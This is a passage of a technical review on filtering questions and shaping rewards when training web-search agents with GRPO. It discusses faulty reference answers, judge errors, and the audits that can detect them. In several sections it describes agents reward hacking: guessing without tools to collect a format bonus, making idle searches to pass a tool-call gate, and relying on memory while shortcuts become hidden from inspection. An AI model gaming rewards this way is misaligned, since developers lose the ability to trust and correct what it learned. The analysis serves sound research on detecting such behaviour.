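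Limits on tool calls and context can also put a question out of reach. OpenAI's o3 model needed up to 40 tool calls on some of WebSailor's questions, while WebSailor can make at most 30, though it could still solve these by searching more efficiently than o3. Li and colleagues also attribute many of WebSailor's errors to exceeding its context limit, the amount of text the model can take in at once.

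In other cases the reference answer is wrong. One of the two sample questions that Li and colleagues print asks for a musical piece closely associated with a South American capital, by a composer who trained in western Colombia. The reference answer is "the Rue de Rivoli", a street in Paris. A song could have that title, but the answer looks like an error. If so, an agent that finds the right piece will be marked wrong every time.

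A question may also have several valid answers, which Li and colleagues say partly explains the low accuracy on their questions. Like Gao and colleagues, they replace exact details with vague ones, so a second answer may fit. They can guarantee that the reference answer meets every condition in the question, but not that it is the only answer that does.

Finally, the page with the evidence may have disappeared, or the search server may have been down during the test.

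| Why no attempt succeeds | Can a better agent solve it? | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Too hard for the agent | Yes | See whether a stronger agent solves it |
| Needs more tool calls than the limit | Only by searching more efficiently | Repeat the test with a higher limit |
| Wrong reference answer | No | See whether several strong agents agree on another answer |
| Several valid answers | Only by giving the expected one | Test the rejected answers against every condition |
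| Page gone | Only if the evidence is also elsewhere | Reopen the pages behind the question |
| Tool failure | Yes, once the tool works | Read the error logs and repeat the test |

### Does discarding unsolved questions clean the data?

Some developers say that filtering removes faulty questions. Wu and colleagues call dynamic sampling "crucial" to WebDancer's training because it lets the agent ignore invalid or noisy synthetic questions. Gao and colleagues say that the filter used during ASearcher's training removes questions with incorrectly labelled answers, along with those the agent already answers well.

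WebDancer had a particular need for such a filter. Wu and colleagues first had stronger models attempt the questions, then used the good attempts for supervised training and the leftover questions for reinforcement learning. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions are faulty, and the stronger models produce a usable attempt for 60% of the sound questions and none of the faulty ones. The faulty share then rises from 5% of the original questions to almost 12% of the 430 left over.

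However, a filter that removes faulty questions can also remove many sound ones. Suppose another 1,000 questions consist of 50 that are unsolvable, 200 with a pass rate of 0.05 and 750 with a pass rate of 0.4. If the judge makes no mistakes and each question gets 8 rollouts, all 50 unsolvable questions, about 133 of the hard ones and about 13 of the rest will have no successes. The filter discards these roughly 196 questions, about three quarters of which are sound. It also removes two thirds of the hard questions, which a developer who wants a demanding training set would most like to keep.

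A stronger model can help separate hard questions from faulty ones. In an early stage of Rufus-Air's training, on competitive programming, Chang and colleagues removed every problem that a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, never solved. They then ran their own model four times on each remaining problem and removed only those it always solved. They kept the problems that the stronger model could solve and their own could not, because these might produce successes later. In the search stage, by contrast, they dropped every question that their agent never solved.

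This check has limits on the web. The stronger model may also fail to answer a sound question, and its success is only as trustworthy as the grader. Tests can check code, but a web answer usually needs an LLM judge.

### How faulty questions pass as hard ones

Suppose a question is unsolvable, and the judge wrongly accepts 2% of the answers to it. If its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one apparent success in 8 rollouts is:

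1 − 0.98^8 = 14.9%

Four or more false successes are extremely unlikely, so nearly all of these questions fall in Rufus-Air's band of 1 to 3 correct and enter the training set as "hard but demonstrably solvable".

A strict band can even raise the share of faulty questions. Rufus-Air's difficulty test kept about 2,200 of roughly 27,500 questions (8%). If 5% of the 27,500 were unsolvable and the judge had the same 2% error rate, about 205 unsolvable questions would pass the test and make up 9% of the final set. The 5% and 2% are assumptions, not measurements of Rufus-Air. The share would rise from 5% to 9% because a faulty question would have a 15% chance of entering the band, compared with 8% for the average question in the pool.

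Dynamic sampling doesn't fix this during training. An unsolvable question produces a mixed group only when the judge marks a wrong answer as correct, so every group from that question that passes the filter contains a rewarded wrong answer. With 16 rollouts, an unsolvable question produces a mixed group 28% of the time. Under Rufus-Air's formula, a single false success gets an advantage of +0.94, the same as a single real success. WebSailor's method might also copy the group.

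These figures would change if the judge's mistakes were not independent. For example, an agent may give the same wrong answer in all 8 rollouts, and the judge may accept all of them or none, which would make mixed groups rarer.

Requiring at least two successes in 8 rollouts would cut the chance of admitting an unsolvable question from 15% to 1%, but it would also cut the chance of keeping a sound question with a pass rate of 0.1 from 57% to 19%. Another safeguard, which requires no new searches, is to have a second judge check the rare successes. If the second judge also accepts 2% of wrong answers and the two judges err independently, the chance of admitting an unsolvable question falls to about 0.3%. Two similar models may well make the same mistakes, so the real benefit would probably be smaller.

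Questions with several valid answers can pass the filter even when the judge follows the reference exactly. Suppose a question has three valid answers, and a competent agent finds each equally often. Only one matches the reference, so the measured pass rate is one third, and the question has a 70% chance of entering Rufus-Air's band. If the judge accepted all three answers, the agent would always succeed and the filter would remove the question as too easy. In training, the agent gets a positive advantage for one valid answer and a negative advantage for the other two, although the research behind them may have been equally good.

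A wrong reference answer can do more damage if it is common online. Gao and colleagues point out that web pages disagree about China's medal count at the 2012 Olympics, because doping disqualifications changed it. If a question asks for the current total but its reference answer comes from an outdated page, an agent that copies the first result may earn the reward, while one that checks the official reports earns nothing. The group of attempts looks useful for training because it mixes successes and failures, but it teaches the agent not to check official reports.

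### Helping the agent reach a first success

Developers who want to keep hard questions can first make the agent better at solving them. Before reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues fine-tune WebSailor on attempts by stronger open models. They keep only attempts with a correct answer, more than 5 tool calls and at most 32,000 tokens. Another model then replaces the original reasoning in these attempts with shorter explanations of each action.

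Li and colleagues tested this "cold start" by training the same 32-billion-parameter model with and without it. The model that went straight to reinforcement learning improved more during that training but still ended with much lower scores, especially on BrowseComp. It also made far fewer tool calls, though the number rose steadily. They conclude that a cold start is "indispensable" for such difficult tasks.

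The comparison supports using a cold start, but it doesn't isolate the effect of fewer all-failed groups, because the fine-tuned model also learned search strategies from stronger models. WebSailor's reinforcement learning lasted only 50 steps, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap.

A cold start is not always necessary. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning alone to train a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model to search, with synthetic questions over a fixed collection of documents. Ordinary GRPO raised the model's score on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed document collection, from 7.2% to 30.0%. However, the newer base model and fixed collection may have made early successes easier to find.

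A developer can also run more rollouts on hard questions. This makes a rare success more likely, but it gives the judge more chances to make a mistake.

| Rollouts | At least one success on a sound question with a pass rate of 0.01 | At least one false success on an unsolvable question, with 2% judge error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.7% | 14.9% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 27.6% |
| 64 | 47.4% | 72.6% |
| 256 | 92.4% | 99.4% |

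The judge's error rate therefore limits how much extra sampling can help, because with enough rollouts almost every unsolvable question appears solved. At 15 searches per rollout and the prices given earlier, 256 rollouts would also cost about $4 to $19 in search fees per question.

Extra rollouts may not help if the agent never tries the right approach. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) shows this with a toy task in which a model must press coloured buttons in the right order. With the code green-blue-red, the untrained model succeeded 60% of the time, and GRPO raised this to 100% within eight updates. With red-red-green, even groups of 256 attempts contained no success, and the success rate stayed at zero. Someone who kept a list of failed codes would eventually find the right one, but GRPO just samples from the same model again, and a group whose rewards are all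 the same doesn't push that model toward untried codes.

A hint can make the right approach more likely. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), which is about reasoning rather than search, analyzes guided attempts made after a group of failures. If guided attempts are independent and have a fixed success rate, they improve the chance of a first success over the same number of unguided attempts exactly when their success rate is higher. If a hint raises the success rate from 1% to 10%, the chance of a success in 8 further attempts rises from 7.7% to 57%. For the hymn question, the hint might be the writer's name. The agent would still have to learn to find the name itself, so a success with the hint is only partial practice for the full question.

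The simplest option is to set the question aside and test it again later. The Tongyi DeepResearch team renews its pool this way, and *Follow the Mixed Groups* (2026) describes related work on search agents that returns questions from uniform groups to a pool, so that the agent can try them again after it has changed. Retesting can recover sound questions, but each test gives an unsolvable one another chance to pass. With five tests of 8 rollouts each and the same 2% judge error, an unsolvable question has a 55% chance of passing at least once. Developers who retest need to check the rare successes more carefully, or faulty questions will slowly build up in the pool.

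### Learning from searches that fail

Instead of waiting for a success, a developer can reward the useful steps in a failed search. Tao and colleagues do this by measuring whether each tool call makes the reference answer easier to predict. After every call, a frozen copy of the original model reads the search so far and estimates the probability of the reference answer. The "gap" is the negative average log-probability of the answer's tokens, plus a small constant. Each call then gets this basic credit:

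credit = log(gap before the call / gap after the call)

If a call halves the gap, its credit is log 2, or about 0.69. The credit is zero if the gap stays the same and negative if it grows. A fall from 0.4 to 0.2 therefore gets much more credit than a fall from 5.2 to 5.0. The credits for a whole search add up to the logarithm of the ratio of the first gap to the last, so the agent can't increase the total by adding useless calls.

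A search that lists the right page may not help until the agent opens that page. Tao and colleagues therefore average the credit over three calls, giving less weight to the later ones. They add the result to the usual advantage without comparing it across the group, so if all 8 rollouts fail and the usual advantage is zero, the credit for individual calls remains.

With the same questions, tools and answer reward, this raised the 4-billion-parameter model's BrowseComp-Plus score from 30.0% under GRPO to 35.6%. The average over four search benchmarks rose from 29.5% to 34.0%, and a 30-billion-parameter model improved from 32.5% to 38.1%. The gains are consistent, but small differences between single training runs may be due to chance.

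In ABSeeker, Lu and colleagues score each step of the agent's search from 0 to 2. A language model starts from the question and its reference answer and searches the web for the clues that connect them. A scoring model then gives each step a base score of 1, adds 0.8 for finding or confirming a clue and 0.4 for ruling out a wrong candidate, and subtracts 0.8 for wrongly dismissing a clue. Submitting a final answer adds 1 if it is right and subtracts 1 if it is wrong.

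In one example, the answer was the skincare brand CeraVe. The agent found that ceramides were the relevant ingredient and linked them to the brand, which scored 1.8. It later confirmed two facts about L'Oréal, the company that bought the brand, and scored 2.0. It then dropped this evidence and returned to a wrong candidate, which scored 0.2. Its final answer was wrong and scored 0. If only the final answer had been rewarded, all these steps would have received the same score.

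Nearly 10% of the steps in the failed searches that Lu and colleagues examined scored above 1. When they trained the same fine-tuned model with each method, step rewards reached 37.3% on BrowseComp and standard GRPO reached 33.5%. Step rewards also did better on the four other benchmarks. Like Tao and colleagues' results, these come from training on both mixed and all-failed groups. They show that step rewards help search agents, but not how much of the gain comes from questions that GRPO would not have learned from.

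Both methods also depend more heavily on the reference answer than ordinary GRPO does. If the reference is wrong and every attempt fails, a model trained with ordinary GRPO learns nothing from the group, but Tao and colleagues' method would still reward calls that make the wrong answer more likely. Lu and colleagues' search for clues might expose some bad references, but they instruct the model to prove that the known answer is correct, which could encourage it to find support for an error. Developers therefore need questions with more reliable reference answers before they use these methods on groups that a filter would have removed.

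Another approach compares failed attempts without measuring progress toward the answer. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) bases each attempt's advantage on first-visit coverage, which is roughly how much new ground the attempt reaches. One of its case studies uses WebShop, a simulated online shop. Coverage is a less reliable sign of progress on the open web, where an agent can always open another irrelevant page.

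*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) uses failed attempts for training. In one group of eight attempts at a programming task, four reached their text limit without running any code, one stopped after a single failed call, and three ran out of turns while pursuing a faulty algorithm. A teacher model receives what these attempts reveal about the task, and the model in training learns from the teacher. This example involves a code interpreter, so it doesn't show whether the method would help a web agent.

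Partial credit for the final answer can also create differences between failed attempts, but it is less precise. *CoRPO* (2025) points out that a failed attempt gets a positive advantage whenever it scores above the group's average, and argues that a failed attempt should never get one. Suppose seven web searches score 0 and an eighth scores 0.3 for a partly correct list. Subtracting the mean gives the eighth an advantage of +0.26, which reinforces everything the agent wrote, including the mistakes in its answer. Step rewards can mostly avoid this by rewarding a good search query while penalizing the wrong conclusion.

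### Keeping tool failures out of the count

A tool failure requires a different remedy, because the agent may have done nothing wrong. In Rufus-Air's coding-agent stage, Chang and colleagues remove interrupted attempts from the group. The same rule would also help developers of web agents decide which questions to keep.

Suppose a question has a pass rate of 0.25 when the tools work. About 10% of the time, all 8 attempts will fail and the question will look unsolvable. If a server fault ruins each attempt with probability 0.5 and the developer counts ruined attempts as wrong answers, the measured pass rate falls to 0.125 and the chance of 8 failures rises to 34%. Removing the ruined attempts and running replacements restores the original estimate.

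The developer has to define a tool failure narrowly, so that a malformed request, which is the agent's own mistake, still counts against it. Long searches make more calls and so are more likely to hit a server fault. Removing the affected attempts without replacing them would therefore leave too many short searches in the group. Retrying the failed call, where possible, keeps the long search and avoids having to run a new one.

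## Which shortcuts does filtering suppress, and which does it leave or hide?

A difficulty filter counts the agent's correct answers, and a closed-book filter does the same with the tools switched off. Neither checks how the agent reached those answers. A shortcut lets the agent answer correctly without the search and reading that the question's writer intended, so a filter removes a question with a shortcut only if the shortcut pushes the count past a limit.

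Suppose 3 of the 8 rollouts in a group are correct. In two of them, the agent remembered the answer, ran a search and ignored the results. In the third, it found the answer on a page it had opened. The judge scores only the final answer, so all three get the same advantage of +1.29, and training reinforces the two answers from memory along with the one from the page. Filtering before training keeps the question because it falls within the difficulty band, and dynamic sampling keeps the group because it contains both correct and incorrect answers.

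Rollout length can affect which of the two habits training reinforces more. WebSailor weights all tokens equally, so a long search counts for more than a short recalled answer. Rufus-Air weights all rollouts equally, which gives each token in the shorter recalled answer more weight than each token in the search.

### Guessing without tools

Chang and colleagues found a cruder shortcut while developing Rufus-Air. An earlier version of the search reward included a bonus for answers in the required format, and the agent learned to earn it by guessing without using any tools. They removed the bonus.

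A difficulty filter doesn't prevent this kind of guessing and may encourage it. Hard questions produce more groups with no correct answer, and in those groups a small bonus, such as WebSailor's format score, can determine the advantages. Suppose four rollouts immediately guess wrong and receive a bonus of 0.1, while four others search until their budget runs out and receive nothing. If the program subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, each guess has an advantage of +1 and each search has −1. If it only subtracts the mean, as Rufus-Air now does, the advantages are +0.05 and −0.05.

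Removing the bonus may not have fully removed this incentive, because Rufus-Air subtracts 0.1 from a rollout that exhausts its budget without answering. In GRPO, this has the same effect as adding 0.1 to every rollout that answers, because subtracting the group's mean reward cancels any constant added to all rollouts. Chang and colleagues don't give the size of the old bonus or say whether the penalty was already in place. If it was, removing the bonus narrowed the reward gap between a guess and an unfinished search but didn't close it.

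Chang and colleagues also require a rollout to make at least two successful tool calls before it can earn a positive reward, so a correct guess without tools now earns nothing. But this rule checks only that the calls worked, and they acknowledge that a memorized answer with incidental tool use still passes. They look for such cases by inspecting rollouts rather than trying to exclude them through the reward. In their account of the search stage, they don't report how many they found.

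In some groups, the gate could even train the agent to make pointless calls. Suppose the agent remembers the answer in all 8 rollouts, but makes two idle searches in four of them and answers immediately in the others. Without the gate, all eight would receive a reward of 1, so the group would provide no training signal. With the gate, the four with searches would receive 1 and the others 0, so training would favor the idle searches. I infer this from the reward formula and know of no experiment that tests it. Rufus-Air's closed-book filter should make such groups uncommon.

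### Questions with an easier route

Some shortcuts come from the way a question is written. In *FORT-Searcher*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyze questions that describe an answer through several clues. An agent can stop searching once the clues it has verified leave only one possible answer. The minimum amount of searching therefore depends on the easiest set of clues that identifies the answer, however many others the question contains.

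For any set of clues that identifies the answer, they give a lower limit on the number of queries:

queries needed ≥ the larger of (separate retrievals needed to verify the clues, longest chain of queries that each depend on an earlier result)

A question with ten clues can still take only one search if that search verifies enough of them to identify the answer. The researchers name four flaws that make a question easier than intended and give an example of each from public training data.

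| Flaw | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence co-coverage | One page or search result confirms several clues | One result named a Samoan holding company and confirmed its links to hospitality and the Pacific |
| Single-clue selectivity | One clue, or a small set, leaves only one or a few plausible answers | A question gave four clues to a year, but the start of regular color television broadcasts was enough to find 1951 |
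| Exposed constants | The question contains an exact name, phrase, date or number that the agent should have had to discover | A union leader's distinctive remark led directly to his name |
| Prior-knowledge binding | The model names the answer before it retrieves any supporting evidence | The model proposed Cleopatra before its first search |

Prior knowledge varies from model to model, whereas the other flaws can shorten the search for any agent.

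Nobody can list every possible answer or search route on the open web, so Deng and colleagues look for signs of these flaws in successful rollouts. They measure the average number of retrieval calls and the "answer hit time", the step at which the correct answer first appears in a search result or in the model's own text. They also record how often the model names the answer before any result contains it. To compare datasets, they run the same agent on 200 questions sampled from each.

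| Training questions | Step at which the answer first appears | Retrieval calls | Model names the answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiroVerse-Voyager | 5.9 | 30.6 | 5.7% |
| DeepResearch-9K | 3.4 | 47.8 | 27.2% |
| OpenSeeker | 9.3 | 84.7 | 31.9% |
| REDSearcher | 18.7 | 92.1 | 11.8% |
| FORT, by Deng and colleagues | 46.9 | 141.0 | 11.0% |

A developer who measured difficulty by the number of tool calls would rate OpenSeeker's questions as very hard, even though the answer typically appears in the first ninth of the search. MiroVerse-Voyager, which appears to belong to the collection that supplied Rufus-Air's questions, shows the same pattern to a lesser degree. Rufus-Air's filters may have selected better questions from that collection, but Chang and colleagues don't report when answers first appeared in their rollouts.

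An answer that appears early doesn't prove that the agent took a shortcut, since a page listing 50 films may contain the right one long before the agent has any reason to choose it. The measure of prior knowledge, by contrast, can be too low, because it misses answers the model has learned but doesn't write down. Deng and colleagues call the measure conservative for this reason.

They also removed their safeguards against these flaws one after another and tested how well a strong agent solved the resulting questions. Its accuracy rose from 29.0% with all the safeguards to 81.6% with none, and the answer first appeared at step 11.8 on average instead of step 46.5. Accuracy rose most, from 65.0% to 81.6%, when they stopped replacing exact names and values with vaguer descriptions. That was the last safeguard they removed, so its effect might have been smaller with the others still in place.

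These results suggest that an upper limit on the pass rate suppresses some shortcuts, because it removes questions with an easy route that the agent nearly always finds. But if the agent finds the easy route in only 2 of 8 attempts and fails the other 6, the filter keeps the question as a hard one. Training then reinforces the two quick successes. Searching for the most revealing clue first is a sensible habit, so the main harm is that the question gives little practice in the long search it was supposed to require.

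Deng and colleagues tested whether searches make better training data when the answer appears late. They fine-tuned the same model on four sets of 12,000 successful searches. With existing public data, increasing the average length from 40 to 140 retrieval calls raised the BrowseComp score from 47.1% to 49.5%. With their own data, also averaging 140 calls, the score was 52.9%. The answer appeared at step 47.0 on average in their data, compared with step 22.3 in the 140-call public data.

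This is evidence that a long search is more useful when the agent spends more of it looking for the answer. The two datasets also differ in topics, sources and style, which could explain part of the 3.4-point gap. The experiment used only supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how such questions would affect an agent trained on groups of rewarded attempts.

Even these questions have some of the flaws. In a sample of 200 successful searches on them, 40.2% of the individual clues led to only one or two plausible answers, and in 16.0% of the searches the model output the correct answer before finding it.

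### Failing to search, and searching badly

An agent can also develop poor search habits even when the questions are sound. In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter models on two public question sets, with a reward of 1 for an exactly matching answer. They then tested the agents on seven question-answering datasets for three faults: answering without searching, repeating the same query, and sending a malformed or meaningless one.

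At least one of these faults occurred in 23.4% of the 3-billion-parameter agent's rollouts.

| Agent and type of rollout | Retrieved text contained the answer | Final answer was an exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, with a fault | 43.2% | 19.8% |
| 3 billion parameters, no fault | 64.5% | 52.0% |
| 7 billion parameters, with a fault | 37.4% | 17.4% |
| 7 billion parameters, no fault | 67.9% | 56.9% |

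The faults probably caused some of these failures, but they can't explain the whole gap, because hard questions also make an agent more likely to repeat itself. The 19.8% of the smaller agent's faulty rollouts that still produced a correct answer are a bigger problem for a reward based only on the answer. In a mixed group, GRPO would reinforce the wasted queries in those rollouts along with the useful ones.

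Counting visible faults would miss most unsuccessful searches. Wang and colleagues found none of the three faults in two thirds of the cases where the smaller agent failed to retrieve the answer, and in four fifths of such cases for the larger agent. In these cases, the agent had searched in the correct format but had not found what it needed.

The remedy was to train in two stages, first rewarding the agent only if the text it retrieved contained a correct answer, then giving the usual reward for its own final answer. For the 3-billion-parameter agent, this reduced the share of faulty rollouts from 23.4% to 7.0% and raised the share that retrieved the answer from 59.5% to 64.5%. The gain in retrieval is about what you would expect if the faulty rollouts had performed like the others. Rewarding retrieved text creates its own shortcut, because a short answer such as "no" appears on almost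 any page.

Rewarding an agent only for its answers can also make it search too much. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent with such a reward, and by step 50 it almost never answered without searching. The share of searches it made after it already had enough evidence kept rising and approached 50%. When the reward ignores the number of searches, whether an agent searches too little or too much depends on the model, the questions and the rest of the training setup.

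Tang and colleagues also found that the share of questions the agent could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. A closed-book filter run only once, before training, therefore goes out of date, just as a difficulty band does. The problem should be smaller for Rufus-Air, which trained for only 40 steps and had enough questions to avoid repeating any.

### Confirming what the model already knows

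An agent may also make many relevant searches while relying on memory to decide what to look for. *LiveBrowseComp* calls this "intrinsic knowledge dependence" and tests for it by removing the evidence for the right answer.

The test uses BrowseComp-Plus, which labels the documents that support each answer. The researchers removed those documents from the search index but still let the agents search what remained, which was irrelevant documents and "hard negatives" that resemble useful evidence but don't support the answer. Across six models, the average share of questions solved in at least one of four attempts was 26.1% without tools and 6.2% when the agents searched the altered index. MiniMax M2.5's share fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

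If these agents had ignored their search results and answered from memory, removing the evidence should have made little difference. The large drop suggests that they abandoned correct answers they couldn't confirm, or that the misleading documents led them to wrong ones. Their habit was closer to guessing an answer and then checking it than to the shortcut that Rufus-Air's gate leaves open, in which the search results don't affect the answer.

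*LiveBrowseComp* also traces where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model examined, more than half of the queries used information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in search results, and the share exceeded 60% later in the search. When a search returned evidence supporting the answer, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

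I find the second result more worrying than the first, because ignoring evidence that the search has found is harder to defend than starting a query with a guess. Such a query may be reasonable, since a good researcher often proposes a candidate and then searches for evidence about it, especially when a question describes something without naming it.

Guessing and checking works only when the model can make a good guess. On the benchmark's questions about obscure recent facts, where it usually can't, scores with tools were much lower than on BrowseComp. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that DeepSeek v3.2 rose from the bottom on BrowseComp to the top on the new questions, while GLM 5.1 fell from a clear lead among open models to the middle. The agents also took more steps on the new questions, and the cluster of very short searches seen on BrowseComp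 disappeared.

A closed-book filter probably leaves much of this reliance on memory in place, because it misses partial recall, as in the hymn question. But *LiveBrowseComp* tested finished models and didn't compare agents trained with and without such a filter, so its results don't show how much filtering reduces that reliance.

### How success hides a shortcut

When a shortcut solves a question in every attempt, all the attempts earn the same reward, and dynamic sampling drops the group from the batch. As the agent uses the shortcut more, anyone who inspects only the groups used for training will therefore see less of it. This follows from how dynamic sampling works, but none of the studies discussed here tests it.

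Suppose the agent can solve some questions only through a shortcut, and training makes it use that shortcut more often. The table gives the average number of shortcut successes per group of eight attempts, before and after the program drops the uniform groups.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds through the shortcut | Shortcut successes per group attempted | Shortcut successes remaining after uniform groups are dropped |
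|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 7.2 | 3.8 |
| 99% | 7.9 | 0.5 |

Between the second and last rows, the agent's use of the shortcut nearly doubles, but the shortcut's appearances in the training batch fall by almost 90%. A developer could easily mistake this drop for a sign that the agent had stopped using the shortcut.

Keeping the uniform groups would make the shortcut visible but wouldn't correct it. If the shortcut earned the reward, even a mixed group would reinforce it.

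Filtering before training can hide shortcuts in the same way. Chang and colleagues removed the questions that their agent always solved with tools, and they don't report how it solved them. The agent may have answered some through careful research and others from a clue that gave the answer away. The filter removes both kinds, but the agent can still take the same shortcut when a user asks a similar question.

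Permanently removing a question can also prevent training from correcting an answer that goes out of date. For example, an agent might always answer a question about a sports record correctly from memory, until someone breaks the record. If the question were still in use with an updated reference answer, the remembered answer would fail and any attempts that checked the web would get a positive advantage. Retesting old questions, as the Tongyi DeepResearch team does, would help only if the developer also updates the reference answers.

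### Does removing easy questions cause too much searching?

An agent trained only on hard questions may learn to search at length even when it doesn't need to. Li and colleagues acknowledge that WebSailor tends toward "over-thinking", making several tool calls on questions that seem simple. They argue that this isn't clearly a fault, because in many of the cases they examined the agent was checking an answer it had already found against other sources.

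That defense is plausible, but it is based on reading examples, and Li and colleagues don't report how many cases they read or how often a check corrected a mistake. Tang and colleagues would count the same behavior as redundant if the agent already had enough evidence. Whether an extra search is worthwhile depends on how reliable the first source was and how much a mistake would matter to the user.

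Li and colleagues also tested WebSailor on 200 questions drawn at random from the 4,326 in SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. It scored higher than every other method they compared, although with 200 questions each score has a standard error of roughly 2 to 3.5 percentage points. Training on hard questions evidently didn't stop it from answering easy ones. The test measured accuracy but not the number of tool calls, so it doesn't show whether WebSailor searched more than necessary.

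Removing questions that the agent always solves may not cause the extra searching. Those questions would have produced uniform groups, so keeping them wouldn't have taught the agent to stop earlier. The agent could learn that from them only if the reward took the number of searches into account. A strict upper limit on pass rate, like Rufus-Air's, could have more effect because it also removes questions with pass rates of 60% or 80%. Those questions often produce mixed groups, and some of the failures may come from searching until the budget runs out.

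WebSailor's habit could have come from its fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, which used only successful searches with more than 5 tool calls. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues report that the fine-tuned agent made many tool calls from the start of reinforcement learning and that the number stayed stable throughout. They didn't run the most direct test, which would be to train a version with short searches included.

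Rufus-Air's training run provides some evidence against a general drift toward longer searches. Tool calls per rollout first fell and then rose. During the fall, the median successful rollout shortened by about 4 calls and 7,000 tokens, and the median failed rollout by about 7 calls and 16,000 tokens. The pass rate on held-out questions kept improving, so Chang and colleagues conclude that the agent was becoming more concise rather than avoiding its tools.

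The later rise came mostly from a growing number of very long searches. The median number of calls in successful rollouts stayed about the same, but the 90th percentile rose from 40 to 54.5. Rollouts with more than 45 calls increased from 49 to 133, and their success rate rose from 24% to 43%. That works out to about 12 successes early on and 57 later, so of the 84 additional long rollouts, about 45 succeeded and 39 failed. Chang and colleagues' conclusion that the agent spent the added effort on searches that succeed therefore seems too generous.

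On the final benchmarks, the search stage increased tool use on one and reduced it on two others, while scores rose on all three.

| Benchmark | Turns with tool calls, before the search stage | After the search stage | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 70.6 | 75.3 | +3.0 points |
| Seal-0 | 31.6 | 29.8 | +5.4 points |
| HLE-Verified | 33.6 | 28.8 | +3.4 points |

So a strict difficulty band doesn't necessarily make an agent search more on every task. But all three benchmarks are difficult, and Chang and colleagues don't report results on simple factual questions, where excessive searching would be easiest to recognize.

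Very long searches still succeed much less often than short ones. On BrowseComp, Rufus-Air's agent was right in 88% of rollouts that finished within 25 turns of tool use, 64% of those with 25 to 50 turns, and under 30% of those with more than 50. Harder questions take more turns, so stopping every search at 50 turns wouldn't necessarily improve accuracy.

In Tang and colleagues' experiment, a fixed penalty for each search led to lower accuracy than the ordinary answer reward, and training collapsed around step 250 as the agent stopped making searches it needed. Their alternative runs some attempts with search disabled and others with it enabled. If the current model can answer a question without search, correct attempts lose reward for every search. If it needs search, they lose reward only for searches beyond the fewest used in any correct attempt.

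With a 7-billion-parameter model, this method averaged 0.97 searches per question and 48.7% accuracy over seven datasets. HiPRAG, an earlier method that also penalizes unnecessary searches, averaged 2.19 searches and 49.8%. The reduction in searches is large for a loss of about one point, but most questions in these datasets need only very short searches. On harder web questions, one lucky attempt could set the minimum so low that other attempts would lose reward for checking carefully.

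The method also rewards the agent for answering from memory when it can, which Rufus-Air's gate discourages. Answering from memory is efficient when the user only wants a correct answer, but it's a problem when they expect current information or a supporting source.

### Audits for each shortcut

To find shortcuts that filtering hides, developers need to save a random sample of rollouts before dropping any groups. The sample should include groups in which every attempt succeeded. If 5% of successful rollouts use a shortcut, reading 60 of them gives about a 95% chance of seeing it.

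| Shortcut | What filtering does to it | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing without tools | The closed-book filter removes many questions on which it works | Compare the rewards of rollouts with and without tool calls |
| Recalling the answer after idle searches | Dynamic sampling hides it once it always works | Remove or change the evidence and see whether the answer changes |
| Using an easier route through the question | The upper pass-rate limit removes it only if it works often | Record when the answer first appears and which page supports each clue |
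| Repeating queries or making invalid ones | Little direct effect | Count these queries separately in successful and failed rollouts |
| Guessing an answer and then checking it | The closed-book filter removes only questions the model can answer in full | Test the agent on obscure recent facts |
| Searching after the evidence is sufficient | A strict difficulty band may encourage it | Stop some searches early and compare the answers |

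Rufus-Air's gate suggests also checking how many successful rollouts make exactly two tool calls. If many do, the agent may be doing the minimum needed to earn a reward. A developer could rerun those questions on the current model with the tools switched off. If the model still answers correctly, memory could have been enough, although this doesn't prove that the original rollout relied on it.

Changing the evidence is a more direct test. The developer can save the pages from a successful rollout, replace the correct answer with a plausible alternative throughout, including in the model's own earlier notes, and ask the model to answer again from the altered record. A model that relies on the pages should usually give the alternative, while one that ignores them will repeat the original answer. Some models may reject the alternative because they notice it conflicts with other evidence, so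 a person should read a few of those cases.

To check for excessive searching, the developer can find the step at which the agent first had enough evidence and make a copy of the rollout stop and answer there. Comparing that answer with the one from the full search would test Li and colleagues' defense of WebSailor. If the extra searches are useful checks, they should turn wrong answers into right ones more often than the reverse. The test needs failed rollouts as well as successful ones, because a sample of successes would leave out every case in which further searching led the agent away from the right answer.

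## How much of the improvement comes from filtering?

The published scores for web agents don't measure how much of the improvement comes from filtering. WebSailor, ASearcher and Rufus-Air all improved while their developers were filtering questions, but the headline results compare whole agents or whole training stages. Most experiments that compare training with and without dynamic sampling are in mathematics, and their results conflict.

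### What the three recipes compare

WebSailor's 32-billion-parameter agent scored 10.5% on BrowseComp, against 2.5% for WebDancer at the same size. Even the 7-billion-parameter WebSailor scored 6.7%. The larger WebSailor also led WebDancer on xbench-DeepSearch (53.3% to 38.7%) and GAIA (53.2% to 40.7%). But both agents used dynamic sampling, and they trained on different questions and different supervised examples, so the gap doesn't show how much dynamic sampling improves an agent.

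Li and colleagues also compare WebSailor before and after reinforcement learning, which removes the effect of the supervised training. Scores rose on every benchmark, most on the English and Chinese versions of BrowseComp. Success on a single attempt grew proportionally more than success in at least one of three attempts, so the agent mainly became more reliable on questions it could already solve sometimes. GRPO should produce this pattern with or without filtering, since a group of attempts that all receive the same reward provides no reward signal either way.

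The comparison measures the combined effect of the questions, the reward and DUPO. Li and colleagues don't train a version with ordinary GRPO on the same questions, so they don't show that DUPO itself improves accuracy. They argue for using it because it is faster.

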